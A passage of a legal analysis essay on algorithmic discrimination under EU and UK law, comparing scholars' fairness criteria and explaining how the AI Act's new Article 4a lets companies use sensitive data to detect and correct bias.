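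Wachter and her coauthors recommend starting an investigation by comparing a group's share of the people hired with its share of the people rejected. Under the blind rule, B makes up 25% of those hired and 50% of those rejected. A court can then repeat the comparison among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. If it compares people with the same model score, the disparity disappears, because the company hires every high scorer and nobody else. If it compares people with the same years of experience, the disparity may remain. The measure cannot determine which comparison is right, and Wachter and her coauthors want judges to decide.

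The Court of Justice gives Wachter and her coauthors some support, since it has approved of neutral criteria that produce equality in substance. But it also treats preferences as an exception to an individual's right to equal treatment, and in Test-Achats it put a formal rule above accurate statistics. They have a good argument for examining gaps that would remain even with a perfect predictor, but requiring a company to close those gaps needs further justification.

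In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have misclassified too much algorithmic bias, and that much of it is direct discrimination under both EU and UK law. Neither requires a hostile motive. They rely on cases in which the criterion used was inseparable from a protected trait. In James v Eastleigh (1990), for example, a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife did not. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

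Amazon's résumé filter fits this pattern. It took points off for having attended a women's college, so everyone who lost points for that reason was a woman, even though most women lost nothing. If that is direct discrimination, Amazon could not defend the penalty by showing that it improved the filter's predictions. The argument also covers software that learns from biased people's decisions, because the decisions it copies were discriminatory.

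The argument is weaker for the models that cause most concern, which combine hundreds of clues that each correlate loosely with a protected trait. Men also take career breaks, so a penalty for them is not inseparable from sex. Courts could ask whether the clues together amount to the trait, but there is no agreed threshold for this. The Danish ruling also suggests that some national judges will be reluctant to find that a neutral label stands for a protected trait. The equality bodies found only indirect discrimination by Meta, but a claimant who could show that the software used sex to predict who would click would have a stronger case for direct discrimination.

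Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, offer a mathematical model based on UK law, which grew up alongside EU law and has broadly the same principles. They distinguish a person's true probability of some outcome, such as repaying a loan, from the model's estimate of it. The estimation error is:

$$\epsilon = \hat{\pi} - \pi$$

Here π is the true probability and π̂ is the estimate. Their criterion, "conditional estimation parity", requires the average error to be the same in every group, among people who share the same legitimate features:

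$$E[\epsilon \mid x_p, x_l] = E[\epsilon \mid x_l]$$

The protected traits are x_p and the legitimate features, such as income, are x_l. The table shows how the criterion applies to three invented cases. In each case, borrowers from two groups have the same income and debts.

| Case | True chance of repaying (A, B) | Model's estimate (A, B) | Error in points (A, B) | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
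| The model underrates B | 90%, 90% | 90%, 80% | 0, −10 | No |
| The model reports a real difference | 90%, 80% | 90%, 80% | 0, 0 | Yes |
| The developer forces equal estimates | 90%, 80% | 85%, 85% | −5, +5 | No |

On this view, the developer is legally responsible for estimation errors but not for the uncertainty that would remain even with the best possible model. Sargeant and Magnusson also warn that forcing predictions to be equal across groups that truly differ can harm the protected group and may itself be unlawful. If there are no true differences, their criterion amounts to requiring equal predictions for people with the same legitimate features.

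Sargeant and Magnusson also appeal to substantive equality, but they take it to mean that the law sometimes has to recognise real differences between groups, whereas Wachter and her coauthors take it to mean asking where the differences came from. A perfect predictor always satisfies conditional estimation parity, the criterion Sargeant and Magnusson propose, so the criterion is bias-preserving by Wachter's definition. Sargeant and Magnusson partly answer this by asking separately whether the target and the features are legitimate. Their criterion is also hard to check, because nobody observes a person's true probability of repaying. A bank sees only whether past borrowers repaid, not whether the people it rejected would have.

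### Why developers lack the data

Nearly all of these tests require knowing which people belong to which group. Unless an exception applies, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids using "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can audit its model for bias against women far more easily than for bias against Roma applicants.

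Asking for consent often doesn't solve the problem, because job applicants may feel unable to refuse. Guessing ethnicity from names is also risky, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact can receive the same protection as sensitive data. Deliveroo would have faced a similar problem if it had tried to exempt strikers and sick riders from its penalties for late cancellations, because it would have had to record who was on strike and who was ill. It would have been simpler to stop penalising late cancellations.

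Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, use special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to more companies in its Digital Omnibus package. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that such use should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final deal restored the strict necessity standard.

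The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the changes law. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and replaced Article 10(5) with a broader permission in a new Article 4a.

| | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | AI Act since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
| Who may use it | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model |
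| Standard | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |

The permission already applies but the high-risk rules do not, so a developer can start checking for bias before the law requires it. The delay may last longer than the table suggests, because a system that is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

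A company that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit any reuse of the data and protect people's privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes sooner.
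6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on sharing could be a real obstacle for software vendors. Suppose 20 employers use the same hiring model, and each has 30 applicants from a minority group. If the model selects 25% of that group, chance alone would typically move the rate at a single employer by about 8 percentage points, so none of them could detect a modest bias. If they pooled their 600 applicants, this variation would fall to about 2 points. But pooling means showing the data to someone else, and the regulation is unclear on whether a vendor working on the employers' behalf counts as another party.

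Other changes may help people who suspect discrimination. Equality bodies can ask the authorities that supervise AI systems for documents they need for their work, and those authorities can demand the documents from the company. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Permission to use data is not permission to prefer a group

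Article 4a lifts a prohibition in data protection law but does not change discrimination law, which still governs how a company may treat the people it is choosing among. Suppose a company uses ethnicity data and finds that its model scores members of group B 6 points too low for the same quality of work. It may retrain the model on better records, because this removes an error and gives nobody an advantage. If it instead adds points to group B's scores to make up for poor schools, it needs a basis in the rules on positive action.

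The conditions also make Article 4a a poor basis for group-specific thresholds. A model with a different cut-off for each ethnic group needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as it runs. Article 4a is written for a temporary task, after which the company deletes the data. A company could argue that it is correcting bias continuously, but it would then have to show that no other correction would work, including one that leaves ethnicity out of the finished model.

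What counts as bias remains open, so the scholars' dispute has practical consequences. For systems outside the high-risk rules, and for deployers, the regulation refers to biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The blind model in the hiring example scores both groups accurately and still hires A at twice the rate of B. Under Sargeant and Magnusson's approach, the model may contain no error to correct, so a company would struggle to show that it needed ethnicity data for anything more than a check. Wachter and her coauthors would want the company to investigate and justify the gap. If the company looks for an equally accurate model that hires more people from B, the search fits Article 4a best when the company can describe it as avoiding indirect discrimination, since the original model is hard to defend as necessary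 once a better one exists. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether choosing a model in this way treats anyone differently because of ethnic origin.
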